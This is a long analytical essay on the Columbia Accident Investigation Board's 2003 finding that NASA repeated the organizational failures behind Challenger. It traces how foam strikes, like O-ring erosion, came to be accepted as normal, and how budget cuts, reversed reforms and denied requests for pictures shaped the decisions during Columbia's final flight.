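# The Columbia accident report of 2003 and its finding that NASA had not learned from Challenger

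## The two accidents, the two investigations and what the Board claimed

NASA, the American space agency, lost the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 and the shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven crew members. The 13-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its main findings in *Report Volume I* (August 2003). The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational faults that led to the Challenger accident, and that the same faults had helped destroy Columbia. It warned that if NASA left them in place again, the conditions for another accident would remain.

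This is a claim about repetition, so it stands or falls with a comparison between two accidents that looked quite different from the outside.

### What destroyed the two shuttles

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of two solid rocket boosters, a large external tank of liquid fuel, and the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The Challenger accident began with a flaw in a booster, and the Columbia accident began with a flaw in the tank's insulation.

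Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the segments of each booster. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Challenger lifted off on a colder morning than any shuttle before it. A joint in one booster failed to seal, hot gas burned through it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, had seen the danger the evening before. By the Board's account, they used a teleconference linking 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida to recommend a delay. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked them, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, held a vote that excluded their engineers, and came back with approval to launch.

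Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 on mission STS-107. According to the Board, a piece of foam came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch, when the shuttle was about 65,600 feet up and travelling at more than twice the speed of sound. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation, shaped by hand, where the tank joins the orbiter. At 81.9 seconds it struck the front edge of the left wing, near the lower half of the eighth panel of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a material that shields the wing from the heat of re-entry. Nobody noticed the strike until ground teams reviewed the launch film the next day. The crew worked in orbit for 16 days and met all the mission's objectives.

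The foam had opened a breach in the wing. During re-entry, air probably hotter than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit entered through the breach and melted the aluminum structure inside. Columbia's control system held the orbiter on course until it reached denser air over Texas. There the orbiter fell out of control at more than 10,000 miles per hour, 16 minutes before it was due to land.

The Board based this account on five separate lines of evidence: aerodynamics, heating, the timeline of sensor readings, the recovered debris and the launch images. All five indicated a hole near panel 8. They did not establish whether something as light as foam could make one, and many at NASA doubted it. Days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, had held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause.

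The Board therefore tested whether foam could damage the shuttle's heat shield. In SpaceRef's *CAIB Press Conference Transcript 8 April 2003 (Part 2)* (2003), Board member Sheila Widnall said her colleague Scott Hubbard was coordinating trials at the Southwest Research Institute on both RCC panels and heat-resistant tiles. In the decisive test, on 7 July, a gas gun fired a block of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds at roughly 530 miles per hour into a panel 8 that had flown on the shuttle Atlantis. The foam knocked a hole about 16 inches across. The test could not show what happened on 16 January, but it removed the main reason for doubting the other evidence.

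### What the Rogers Commission found in 1986

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate Challenger. It reported in June 1986. Besides examining the failed joint, the commissioners wanted to know why NASA had kept flying when it knew hot gas was eroding the O-rings, and why managers had agreed to launch in the cold despite their engineers' concerns.

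In the Board's summary, many of the Rogers Commission's findings on Challenger concerned management. Warnings about technical problems had not reached the people higher up who needed them. The Flight Readiness Review, the formal meeting at which managers certified each shuttle for launch, had only affirmed the risk assessments that engineers brought to it. The commission devoted a chapter to schedule pressure. NASA had promised frequent launches when it sold the shuttle to the White House, and it treated the shuttle as "operational" when it was still experimental. Spare parts were so short that technicians took them from one shuttle to launch another.

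The commissioners described NASA's safety organization as silent. Budget shortages had reduced its staff, and those who remained lacked both the standing and the independence to stop anything.

### How the Board came to look at history

NASA activated the Board within two hours of losing Columbia's signal, under a plan it had written after Challenger for the next accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who joined the Board's staff, describes what followed in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Seven seats went automatically to holders of government posts, six of them safety directors and one the head of a NASA research center. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose the chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman.

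The agency under investigation had picked the inquiry's leader, and Congress did not like it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that at an early hearing, Representative Sherwood Boehlert said the Board's charter had to be rewritten because its wording did not guarantee independence. Gehman later added five outside members. Three of them joined on 5 March, according to Spaceflight Now's *New members added to Columbia investigation board* (2003): the physicist Douglas Osheroff, the space policy scholar John Logsdon and the former astronaut Sally Ride.

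The enlarged Board decided to give the organizational causes as much weight as the physical one. It explained that complex systems almost always fail in complex ways, and that accident investigators too often blame only the last step. NASA also had a record of ignoring outside advice or making improvements that faded, and Board members had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. Some members of Congress had also asked for a broad examination of human spaceflight instead of a search for one broken part.

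"As much weight" is better read as a judgment about what NASA had to repair than as a measurement, since foam and budgets have no common scale. On that reading, if NASA replaced the foam but left the organization unchanged, the next flaw would follow the same course.

### Sally Ride's echo and Diane Vaughan's theory

Ride, the first American woman in space, was the only person to take part in both investigations. On the Board she belonged to the group that studied how NASA had classified and discussed foam strikes. At a press briefing on 8 April 2003, she recalled that damage to the orbiter's tiles had been a huge concern in the early years, and that people then got used to repairing it between flights. "I think I'm hearing an echo here," she said, as The Washington Times (2003) reported. SpaceRef's *CAIB Press Conference Transcript 8 April 2003 (Part 1)* (2003) also records her saying that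 her group was asking whether NASA's engineers had to prove that it was safe to fly or prove that there was a problem.

Sally Ride was more guarded than her famous phrase about echoes suggests. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sally Ride Hears Echoes in Columbia Disaster* (June 2003), she called the two accidents "very, very different" and said of the echoes, "I don't think that's the overriding message of our investigation at all." The Board's report, published two months later, opened Chapter 8, "History as Cause", with a section titled "Echoes of Challenger".

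Vaughan had a lot to do with that. In 1996 she had published *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a long study of why NASA kept accepting damaged O-rings. Gehman read it two weeks after Columbia broke up, and copies soon circulated in the Board's offices. She testified in public on 23 April 2003, and the Board's archive lists her presentation with the subtitle "Echoes of Challenger?" (Vaughan 2003, in *The Columbia Accident*). She argued that when problems persist even though the people change, the cause lies in the system they work in. A NASA associate administrator phoned her afterwards and spent two hours denying any similarity between the accidents.

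Vaughan began advising the Board informally, joined its staff that summer, and submitted a draft of Chapter 8 on 21 July. The members went through it line by line for four hours. They found the style "bombastic and poetic", and she cut it from 25 single-spaced pages to 18, but by her account all her original points remained. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits her with writing most of the chapter.

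A skeptic can fairly object that the Board had its explanation before it had its evidence. The chairman took up Vaughan's theory in February, and she then wrote the chapter that confirmed it. In July, reporters were still quoting her as an outside expert when she was already on the Board's payroll. She did not tell them, and she later called this deception. The skeptic can also point out that her article is an account of her own influence.

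However, when she testified, she saw a real difference between the accidents. Schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Challenger, but she had found no evidence that it had done so for Columbia. The parallel could have failed on this point, but a field investigator later supplied the evidence. The chapter also had to satisfy the Board's 13 members, who came from several disciplines and included Ride.

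### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan applied her concept of the normalization of deviance first to Challenger and then to Columbia. The term describes how an organization gradually comes to accept departures from its own design rules as normal. "Deviance" here refers to the hardware. The shuttle's specifications allowed neither eroded O-rings nor foam striking the orbiter.

The process starts when engineers find unexpected damage, calculate that the design can tolerate it, and recommend flying again. Their decision becomes a precedent. When the damage recurs, they now expect it, so it no longer looks like a violation, and each safe landing adds to the evidence that it is acceptable. Somewhat worse damage then seems only a small step beyond experience. The Board compared this body of experience to an elastic waistband that stretches to hold larger and larger deviations.

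Engineers and managers at NASA accepted the damage openly, in official reviews, with calculations and signatures. This differs from deliberate rule-breaking, in which a person knows the rule, usually knows the risk, and has a reason to hide what he is doing. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, had compared launching with known problems to Russian roulette. The Board rejected the comparison because a man playing Russian roulette realizes that he may be about to die, whereas people at NASA, judging one launch at a time, believed they had shown the risk to be small. The distinction affects the remedy, because an agency that looks for rule-breakers after such an accident may find hardly any. Following the rules was part of how people came to accept the danger.

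### The argument of Chapter 8

Chapter 8 argues in three steps. It first compares the records of NASA's decisions about O-rings and foam and finds the same pattern in both. NASA accepted the problem once, treated that decision as a precedent, and then accepted the problem routinely.

According to the Board, the White House and Congress accepted NASA's ambitious plans but held down the money for them. NASA's leaders responded by cutting staff, handing work to contractors and holding to tight schedules, which weakened the flow of information and the safety organization that might have caught the pattern. The Board said this happened before Challenger and again before Columbia.

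Finally, the chapter compares the last decision before each loss: the teleconference in 1986 and the handling of the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit. Both times, worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger but lacked the data to do it. NASA, under a tight budget, had classed the problem as minor and so had never spent the money and time on the tests that would have produced that data.

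Gehman at first resisted the chapter's claim that "History is cause." He told Vaughan that history "is a scene setter, not a cause", and she wrote her draft to change his mind. She argued that past decisions still affected NASA in January 2003 because they had determined what managers believed about foam, which tests existed, and whose objections counted. Budget pressure alone would not explain the outcome, since NASA stopped launches in the same period, sometimes for months, to repair faults it considered serious. The outcome resulted from that pressure combined with the particular history of foam.

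The Board did not excuse everyone in print, though an argument of this kind can seem to. It wrote that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems simply by retiring or transferring them. It did not say how much responsibility belonged to whom. During the writing, one of the Board's people had gone further, saying of the manager who turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing that she was "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time." The members cut a sentence from Vaughan's draft that named three middle-level managers and placed responsibility higher up. They kept its substance, and told the White House and Congress to recognize how their own decisions had contributed to the accident.

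## How foam strikes came to be accepted, as O-ring erosion had been

The engineers who designed the shuttle treated debris as a danger. They specified that the external tank should shed nothing from its critical zone, on the pad or during ascent, except material that heating would normally wear away. They assumed only tiny particles would hit the orbiter, so they required its thermal protection system (the tiles and RCC panels) to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. A penny that falls 13 inches lands with about that much energy. The same simple calculation, which is not the Board's, gives about 16,000 foot-pounds for the foam block in the July 2003 test, over two million times as much.

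NASA did not meet these requirements on any flight. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across, and the Board concluded that foam had probably caused most of the damage.

### The foam record from STS-1 to STS-112

After the first flight, in April 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known there would be so much debris, "they would have had a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight."

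The first known loss of foam from the bipod ramp came on STS-7, in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece broke away. NASA recorded it as an In-Flight Anomaly, a problem that had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly at the next Flight Readiness Review because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The closing documents described the repairs in detail, but nobody had corrected the foam. Three years later the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, cited NASA's handling of foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the agency managed risk.

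In December 1988 debris hit Atlantis about 85 seconds into STS-27R. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said the orbiter "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." After landing, engineers counted 707 dents, 298 of them over an inch, and found one tile missing. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminum plate. Gibson told the Board that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. The debris had come from the nose cap of a booster, and NASA changed the cap's material, so it was evidently able to treat debris as a threat and fix the source. The investigators also urged NASA to look for designs that would eliminate other sources of debris or limit the damage, but the Board found that NASA had done little to harden the orbiter against foam.

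In the early 1990s NASA began to call foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. After foam broke off the bipod area a second time, on STS-32R in January 1990, engineers supposed that trapped gas was pushing it off and poked small vent holes to release the gas. Experiments for the Board later suggested other mechanisms. In January 1992 STS-42 lost two more large pieces from another part of the tank, and for the first time NASA launched the next mission with the foam anomaly still open. That mission, STS-45, came back with two gouges in an RCC panel on the right wing. Managers judged the cause "most likely orbital debris" and closed the matter, though NASA's safety office was still uneasy two days before the following launch.

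STS-50, in June 1992, lost a piece of the bipod ramp measuring 26 by 10 inches and landed with the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. Two NASA offices closed the case for different reasons. The office that oversaw how the shuttle's parts worked together called the damage an "accepted risk", meaning a threat that NASA could not fully remove but judged tolerable. The tank project called it "not a safety-of-flight issue", meaning it posed no threat. NASA was still using both descriptions ten years later.

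By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies by noting that the damage was "in-family", or within past experience and understood. But NASA understood the problem poorly, and no one noticed two further bipod losses, on STS-52 and STS-62, until the Board made NASA look through its old pictures in 2003.

NASA still worked on foam when the damage looked unusual. STS-87, flown in November 1997, returned with 109 dents larger than an inch. Over the next nine flights the tank project thinned and vented the foam on the panels responsible, and managers closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was the level of earlier flights. NASA was now judging success by the usual amount of damage and no longer by the design rule.

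On 7 October 2002 STS-112 lost a piece of the bipod ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches. It struck the ring that joins a booster to the tank and left a hole about 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. The program's managers, chaired by Ron Dittemore, refused and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. This was the first known bipod loss that NASA did not class as an anomaly. The project's answer was due on 5 December, after the planned launch of STS-113, and managers later postponed the deadline until after STS-107.

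### The case for launching STS-113

Jerry Smelser, who ran the tank project, showed managers two slides on foam at the STS-113 Flight Readiness Review on 31 October. He argued that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue, that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp, and that nobody had changed the ramp in years. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk".

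Smelser's statements about the design were false. NASA had changed the ramp beginning with the 76th tank, and STS-112 had flown with the 115th. Even if the statements had been true, they would not have been reassuring, since an unchanged ramp that has shed foam will presumably shed it again. Smelser also noted that the technicians who shaped the ramps all had over 20 years' experience, which did not lower the risk, and that the probability of a loss was no higher or lower than before. The Board replied that he could just as accurately have said it was as high as before. His remaining argument was that foam had not yet done serious harm.

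NASA's headquarters safety office added an estimate that the ramp had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam. The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The office used only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, which excluded the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. It treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had seen the right one lose foam, and it counted flights without usable pictures as flights without losses. The office may have reached its figure by counting one loss among the 122 ramps on 61 flights, or 0.8 percent. The Board counted only flights with adequate pictures and found that the left ramp had lost foam on 7 of 72, or about 10 percent.

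The Board did not calculate what these rates implied for the next two launches. At 7 in 72, the chance of at least one foam loss in two flights is 1 − (65/72)², or about 18.5 percent, compared with 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent, using NASA's figure. Some of the gap is due to hindsight, because the Board's seven losses include STS-107 and the two that NASA had missed. However, the four losses NASA knew of in October 2002, out of 71 flights with pictures, still give about 11 percent.

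The six bipod foam losses before STS-107 had not destroyed an orbiter, but they were weak evidence that such losses were safe. If each loss had the same chance *p* of destroying the orbiter, the probability of six harmless ones in a row was (1 − *p*)⁶, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 39 percent. At the conventional 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore could not rule out a 39 percent chance that the next loss would be fatal. With only the four losses NASA knew about, the limit rises to 53 percent. These are upper limits, and the real risk may have been far lower. The 110 safe landings before STS-113 put a tighter limit on the risk per flight, but that limit was still 2.7 percent, or 1 in 37.

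All these calculations assume that flights are independent and that the risk stays constant. These assumptions are crude, given that STS-62 lost a piece of foam measuring 1 by 3 inches and STS-50 lost one measuring 26 by 10 inches.

NASA had access to better methods. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. They also found that about 15 percent of the tile area carried 85 percent of the risk, so where debris hit mattered a great deal. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it.

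At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned both Smelser's rationale and the older finding of "accepted risk". The participants settled on "accepted risk" and signed the certificate for launch. STS-113 flew at night, and no camera recorded whether it lost foam. Program rules required managers to discuss open anomalies before a launch, but not open "actions", which was how the foam loss on STS-112 had been labeled in October. The documents for the STS-107 review contain no discussion of that loss. Several managers later said that accepting the STS-113 rationale had been a serious error.

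### The same steps with the O-rings

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, had traced a similar series of decisions about the boosters. Each joint between booster segments had a primary O-ring and a secondary one behind it. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring. On STS-2, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight.

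Erosion returned in February 1984. Thiokol's engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted further erosion because of that 5 percent margin. As with the tiles after STS-7, it had decided that the hardware could withstand the damage and had not fixed the cause. NASA had also made erosion more likely by changing how it tested the seals. Technicians forced air into the joints, and NASA had raised the pressure even though engineers knew that this could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through. After the change, more than half of all flights had damage in the joints between segments.

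The clearest warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch up to then. Soot blew past primary rings, and for the first time heat reached a secondary one. Thiokol told NASA that cold made this more likely, but it also described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. It judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable." The 18-page analysis had been cut to one page by the time it reached the top-level review, and that page cited the 1984 decision as a precedent but did not mention temperature. The Board saw the same reasoning after the foam strike on STS-112, when NASA acknowledged that the piece of foam was large but reasoned that it had done no serious harm and that such a hit was unlikely to happen again.

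No one had put together the full record of earlier flights before either accident. All four flights with O-rings at 63 degrees or colder had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before Challenger, and the Board found no adequate analysis of trends in foam loss.

According to the Rogers Commission, NASA changed the joint's formal rating from "Criticality 1-R" to the more serious "Criticality 1" in December 1982, after tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal. The 1-R rating was for parts with a backup, and 1 was for parts whose single failure could destroy the shuttle. But managers then signed a waiver so that flights could continue, and many people at NASA and Thiokol went on calling the secondary ring a backup. Some documents still listed the old rating years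 later. The Board mistakenly wrote that NASA had demoted the joint from 1 to 1-R.

In mid-1985 Thiokol found that a primary ring at a booster's nozzle had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which required managers to deal with the problem before each flight, and then waived it for one flight after another. In December Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. When the commissioners asked his colleague Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, listed the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error, but because of the entry, the constraint did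 not come up at Challenger's readiness review. The rules on "actions" similarly kept foam out of the review for STS-107.

### Where the parallel is weaker

The Board acknowledged two differences between the foam strikes and the O-ring erosion. NASA had expected some tile damage from the beginning and budgeted for repairs, so foam damage fitted into an existing maintenance routine, whereas nobody had planned to replace burned O-rings. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like those the booster engineers had written about the O-rings.

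A third difference, which the Board passed over, is that O-ring damage worsened, whereas NASA's official description of the danger from foam changed much more than the damage did. In Chapter 8, the Board described both problems as worsening damage that NASA gradually came to treat as within its experience. But it also found that foam shedding had stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's life. It called the STS-112 strike "the biggest foam hit to date", although STS-7 and STS-50 had lost broader pieces.

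### Shared belief or power

The Board's reply to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette concerns what people at NASA believed, but his main complaint was about their reasoning. He told the Rogers Commission that NASA lowered its standards "because we got away with it last time", even though a seal that burns partway through and holds may still be unsafe. The Board agreed with him on this and quoted him at length in its chapter on foam.

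The claim about what people believed rests largely on Vaughan's research. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began her study of Challenger expecting to find misconduct. She examined the three most controversial apparent violations of NASA's rules and found that managers had complied each time. A waiver, for example, was a signed exception that followed an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman when he saw it on the booster charts, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA had told its engineers before the first launch to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

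Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, argued that her account excused the decision-makers. He said NASA had chosen the Thiokol booster over designs its own evaluators rated higher, to save money. The Rogers Commission's report supports him on cost and on the design score, where Thiokol came fourth, though the company tied for second on overall suitability. Allinson also quoted Vaughan's statement that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system", and asked how anyone could call that a mistake. He thought it irrelevant that middle managers had broken no rule when they failed to report the engineers' objections on the eve of the launch, because "urgent conditions cry out for rules to be violated". No one had told the crew about those objections either.

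Some testimony supports his view. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, believed the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." One of the booster managers told Vaughan that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because a booster that sank cost money and an eroded O-ring did not.

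Vaughan accepts that the pressure existed but argues that it affected managers and engineers alike. Both had the same training, which had taught them to expect tight budgets and to trade cost and schedule against safety. She calls this shared outlook the "culture of production". The engineers who opposed the launch of Challenger had themselves written the earlier assessments that found it safe to fly with erosion, so no manager had needed to bully them into accepting it.

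That last point is strong, but she sometimes plays down the dissent. She faults the Rogers Commission for reporting that the NASA engineer Leon Ray had called the joint design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had only said that making no change would be unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint reports his words correctly, and it also quotes a 1979 memo, which Ray wrote for his superior to sign, calling Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable". She also reads the word "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo by Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly as a routine category of failure, but it does not sound routine when he writes of "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life" and of his "honest and very real fear".

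By that summer, at least some engineers no longer shared the belief, and it prevailed because of who still held it. The Board partly conceded this when it described the dominant view at NASA as "the managerial view". Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, objects that explaining disasters by culture can hide conflicting interests and unequal power inside an organization. She is criticizing popular talk of "safety culture", and she counts Vaughan among the more skeptical scholars of the subject, but her warning applies to any account that attributes a belief to NASA as a whole.

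Shared belief explains most of the foam record well, since the Board found no group of engineers who had fought over foam for years. It explains October 2002 less well. Managers had classed every earlier bipod foam loss they knew of as an In-Flight Anomaly, and their photo analysts advised them to do the same for the loss on STS-112. They broke with that habit when an open anomaly might have delayed the next launch and, with it, the space station schedule. The Board thought that years of conditioning and the schedule had both played a part. Vaughan's "culture of production" can also explain this case, because it included schedule pressure from the start, but then it is no longer an alternative to pressure as an explanation. She and Allinson would then disagree mostly about whether people who have come to see such pressure as a normal part of the job are mistaken or culpable when they give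 in to it.

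## How the reforms made after Challenger were undone, and what that meant during Columbia's flight

In 1986, the Rogers Commission tried to protect NASA's decisions from schedule pressure. It asked for an independent safety office, stronger central management of the shuttle program, and a flight rate that matched the agency's resources. NASA responded to each request, but it never fully carried out the safety reform, and other reforms were later undone.

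### The safety office

The commissioners wanted a safety office at headquarters whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency. In July 1986 the administrator, James Fletcher, created the office but did not give it that authority. NASA's space flight centers kept their own safety organizations, which reported to the center directors and got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

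In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. In March 2000 a review team that NASA had set up after two close calls on a single flight urged the agency to make its safety staff independent overseers again, not just auditors.

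The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003, one official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. This left one person responsible for checks that should have involved separate people. When the Board published its report, Board member John Barry told journalists that there was still evidence of a "silent safety program", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

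### Control of the program

The Johnson Space Center ran the shuttle program before Challenger, but the managers of the shuttle's parts felt more accountable to their own centers than to the program. The Rogers Commission found that managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, had failed to pass on safety information. NASA therefore moved control of the program to headquarters in Washington.

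In February 1996 Daniel Goldin, then NASA's administrator, returned management of the shuttle program to the Johnson Space Center. He believed that headquarters should set strategy and leave operations to the centers. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the shuttle program at headquarters, objected that this would restore the flawed arrangement from before Challenger. "It is a safety issue," he said. Goldin heard his arguments several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

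Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, returned management of the program to headquarters in 2002, and O'Connor came back that year as NASA's head of safety. NASA had therefore formally restored this reform before Columbia's last flight, so its reversal in 1996 cannot by itself explain the accident. The Board made the narrower claim that Johnson's years in charge had revived some of the old rivalries and communication problems between centers. Headquarters was also less able to manage the program than before, with 12 civil servants working on the shuttle in 2003, down from 120 in 1993.

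### Money, staff and flights

The Rogers Commission also told NASA to set a flight rate "consistent with its resources". Demand fell at first, because President Reagan ended NASA's business of launching private satellites and the military turned to other rockets. But between its return to flight in September 1988 and Columbia's last mission, the shuttle flew 87 times, or about six times a year. It had averaged about five flights a year before Challenger, and NASA's resources had fallen from the early 1990s.

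The Board estimated that the shuttle program lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. Its own tables suggest a somewhat smaller loss, with the White House's budget request for the shuttle falling from $4.13 billion in 1993 to $3.28 billion in 2002, or about a third after inflation. The 40 percent figure may count from 1991, where the Board's chart of the shuttle budget begins. Some of the early reduction came when Congress canceled a new booster motor, and that cut did not affect daily operations.

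In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that NASA must pay for any cost overruns on the International Space Station out of its human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large program in that budget. In fiscal year 1997 alone, NASA transferred $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

The shuttle's workforce shrank 42 percent, from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of civil servants in it fell by more than half. When people warned Goldin in 1994 that budget cuts would affect safety, he called the claim "a bunch of crap".

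In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, made a technical argument for going further. It described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" that needed considerably less NASA oversight. It recommended freezing the design, giving operations to a single company and reducing the safety staff "without reducing safety". NASA's outside safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to protest that NASA was abolishing a system in which government and contractor engineers checked each other's work.

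NASA took Kraft's advice and in October 1996 signed an operations contract with United Space Alliance, a company owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35 percent of any savings. NASA cut its mandatory inspections by more than half and relied more on monitoring the contractor.

The evidence that these changes made the shuttle less safe is mixed. A 1994 analysis called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up", and the safety panel reported in November 1996 that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The Board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk, though it thought the new division of responsibilities had made communication harder. By 2000 NASA's leaders had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far and stopped them. The Board concluded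 that by Columbia's last flight the program was "operating too close to too many margins".

### The countdown to Node 2

In January 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget. The new Bush administration cut it back to a version called "core complete". The last American piece of this version was Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories. NASA had to show that it could finish this version on time and within budget before the White House would consider a larger station. O'Keefe presented the plan to Congress as deputy head of the White House budget office, and months later he became head of NASA, which had to carry it out.

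NASA scheduled the launch of Node 2 for 19 February 2004, which by all accounts was realistic when managers approved it. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded all the shuttles because of cracks in the engines' fuel lines but kept the Node 2 date, which left less than 16 months to launch 10 flights. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. Managers scheduled work over the winter holidays, reduced some tests and planned a third daily shift. In December 2002 they told O'Keefe that Node 2 would probably launch between 19 March and 19 April, but they left the official target unchanged.

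Columbia's last mission did not go to the station, but managers planned to refit the orbiter as soon as it landed so that it could take over a station flight later in 2003. The schedule no longer had room to delay any mission. One employee told investigators that it made no sense "why at all costs we were marching to this date".

### Three requests for pictures

The analysts who discovered the foam strike on 17 January 2003 could not see what it had done to the wing. According to a NASA teaching case (NASA, 2013), none of the 12 ground camera sites had a clear image of the impact, and nobody had ever seen such a large strike so late in the ascent. One camera was out of focus because its lens had been badly maintained. The Board attributed the general decline in NASA's launch photography to cuts in funding and camera staff.

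That day Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. On 21 January Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager in Houston, a similar question. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analyzing the strike, made the third request that afternoon. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote to his superiors, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent it through Johnson's engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers later said they had seen it as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

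Hale and Austin each contacted the military, which began looking for suitable equipment. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that made decisions about the flight, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said they did not. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes obtained by the Board, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it."

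The engineers took this as the answer to their own request. A manager at United Space Alliance told Rocha's co-chair, Pam Madera, that the program would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They wanted pictures to judge how bad the damage was, but they had to show that it was bad before they could get them. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

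### What the engineers and managers concluded

Without pictures, the team had to rely on an equation called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate a heat-resistant tile. For a given type of debris and tile, the predicted depth is proportional to

*d* × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3)

where *L* is the length of the debris, *d* its diameter, *V* its speed at right angles to the surface, and *V*₀ the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Engineers had checked the equation only against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team estimated that the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. It entered a diameter of 6 inches, when the validated range ended at 2.

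Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result because the equation had overestimated the damage in small tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Those were reasonable corrections for small debris, but nobody had shown that they applied to a piece this large. For the RCC panels on the front of the wing, the team used a similar equation based on tests with ice. That equation predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and on one of its possible paths the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not get through because it was less dense than ice. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and its more experienced engineers in California were not actively involved in interpreting the results.

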